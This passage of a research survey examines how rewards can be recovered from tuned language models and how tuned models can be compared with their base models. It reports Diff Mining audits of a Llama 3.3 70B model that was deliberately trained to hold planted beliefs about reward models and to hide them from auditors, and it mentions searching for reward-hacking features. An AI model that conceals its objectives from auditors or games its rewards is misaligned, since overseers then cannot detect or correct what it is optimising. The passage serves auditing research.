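On a small program-writing task, this reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples in every run. GRPO with a reward only for complete success did not reach 90% within 512,000 samples. The scores work well for training, but because they are numbers, they also rank the program that passes only the third test against the others, and the feedback contained no such ranking. Reading the scores as the model's goal would therefore attribute to it a preference between tests that it was never trained to have.

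Bookkeeping alone does not explain why log-ratios sometimes predict things. In Liu, Liu and Cohan's DPO models, for example, log-ratios usually ranked the better of two held-out responses higher. The third view therefore seems the right default, and the other two become more than notation where the reward or the evidence predicts something beyond the policy it came from. Examining one exactly optimal policy cannot distinguish the three views, because they agree about all its probabilities.

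### Rewards recovered from trained models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a reward from behaviour alone. They used PPO with a KL penalty to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. They then trained a new reward model, a single adjustable layer on top of a frozen language model, to score non-toxic outputs of the tuned model above toxic outputs of the original. On 500 held-out sentences, the recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

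They also used the recovered rewards to tune models again. The table gives the probability of a toxic continuation on a public set of prompts:

| Stage | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Tuned with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Tuned with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Tuned with a reward recovered from a badly tuned model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

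For the smaller model, the recovered reward did about as well as the original reward. The larger model's results are less informative because the original tuning had barely changed that model. When the tuning had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward was 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

These results probably overstate how much of the toxicity detection came from the tuned models' behaviour. The pairs used for fitting came from 1,500 sentences already labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the test sentences came from the same dataset. A layer trained on those labels would learn to detect toxicity even without a tuned model. The researchers also knew which property to look for, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not.

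The experiment shows how ambiguous a recovered reward can be. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward model after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these models classified about equally well but assigned quite different rewards. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers see this as a useful range of interpretations, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how a model would trade toxicity against something else, because those rewards imply different trades.

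*IR³* (2026) also reconstructs a tuned model's objective as a separate reward network, so that researchers can search the network for features linked to reward hacking. It argues that DPO's implicit reward is harder to inspect because it is tied to the policy's own log-probabilities. However, fitting a separate network brings back the ambiguity that Joselowitz and colleagues found.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a tuned model with its base without fitting a reward. It runs both models on ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 samples, and subtracts the base's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token, from the tuned model's. The difference equals the token's log-ratio plus a constant for that context, so it ranks the tokens in the same order as the log-ratio does. The method then lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at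 each position and counts which tokens appear most often.

They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. In an earlier exercise with such a model, some auditing teams failed to uncover its hidden objective after tens of hours of work. One pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. These are four of them:

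| Rank | Token | Planted belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kotlin | Reward models penalise a certain feature in Kotlin code |
| 8 | chocolate | Reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate |
| 31 | JavaScript | Reward models penalise semicolons in JavaScript |
| 32 | Hindi | Reward models penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers |

The log-ratio showed the subject of each belief but not its direction. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" both rose, although the Kotlin belief concerns a penalty and the chocolate belief a bonus. Reading the log-ratios as rewards would imply that the model gains something by mentioning Kotlin. Kocher and colleagues also matched the tokens to a known list of beliefs, which is easier than working out a belief from a token.

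The result also depends on the text used for the comparison. Spanish text brought out colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and mathematics problems brought out a belief about writing probabilities as odds. In another model, trained on documents about cake baking and Python comments, one group of raised tokens was almost entirely fragments of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents. The log-ratio therefore reflects the style of the training data as well as its content.

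A related method, logit diff amplification, comes closer to testing a prediction at another β. It multiplies the difference between the two models' logits as the tuned model generates text. As in decoding-time realignment, this approximates the optimum for a smaller β. According to Kocher and colleagues, it makes rare behaviours from fine-tuning more frequent, so the log-ratios carry some information about what more of the same training would produce. Too large a multiplier makes the text incoherent, possibly before some behaviours appear.
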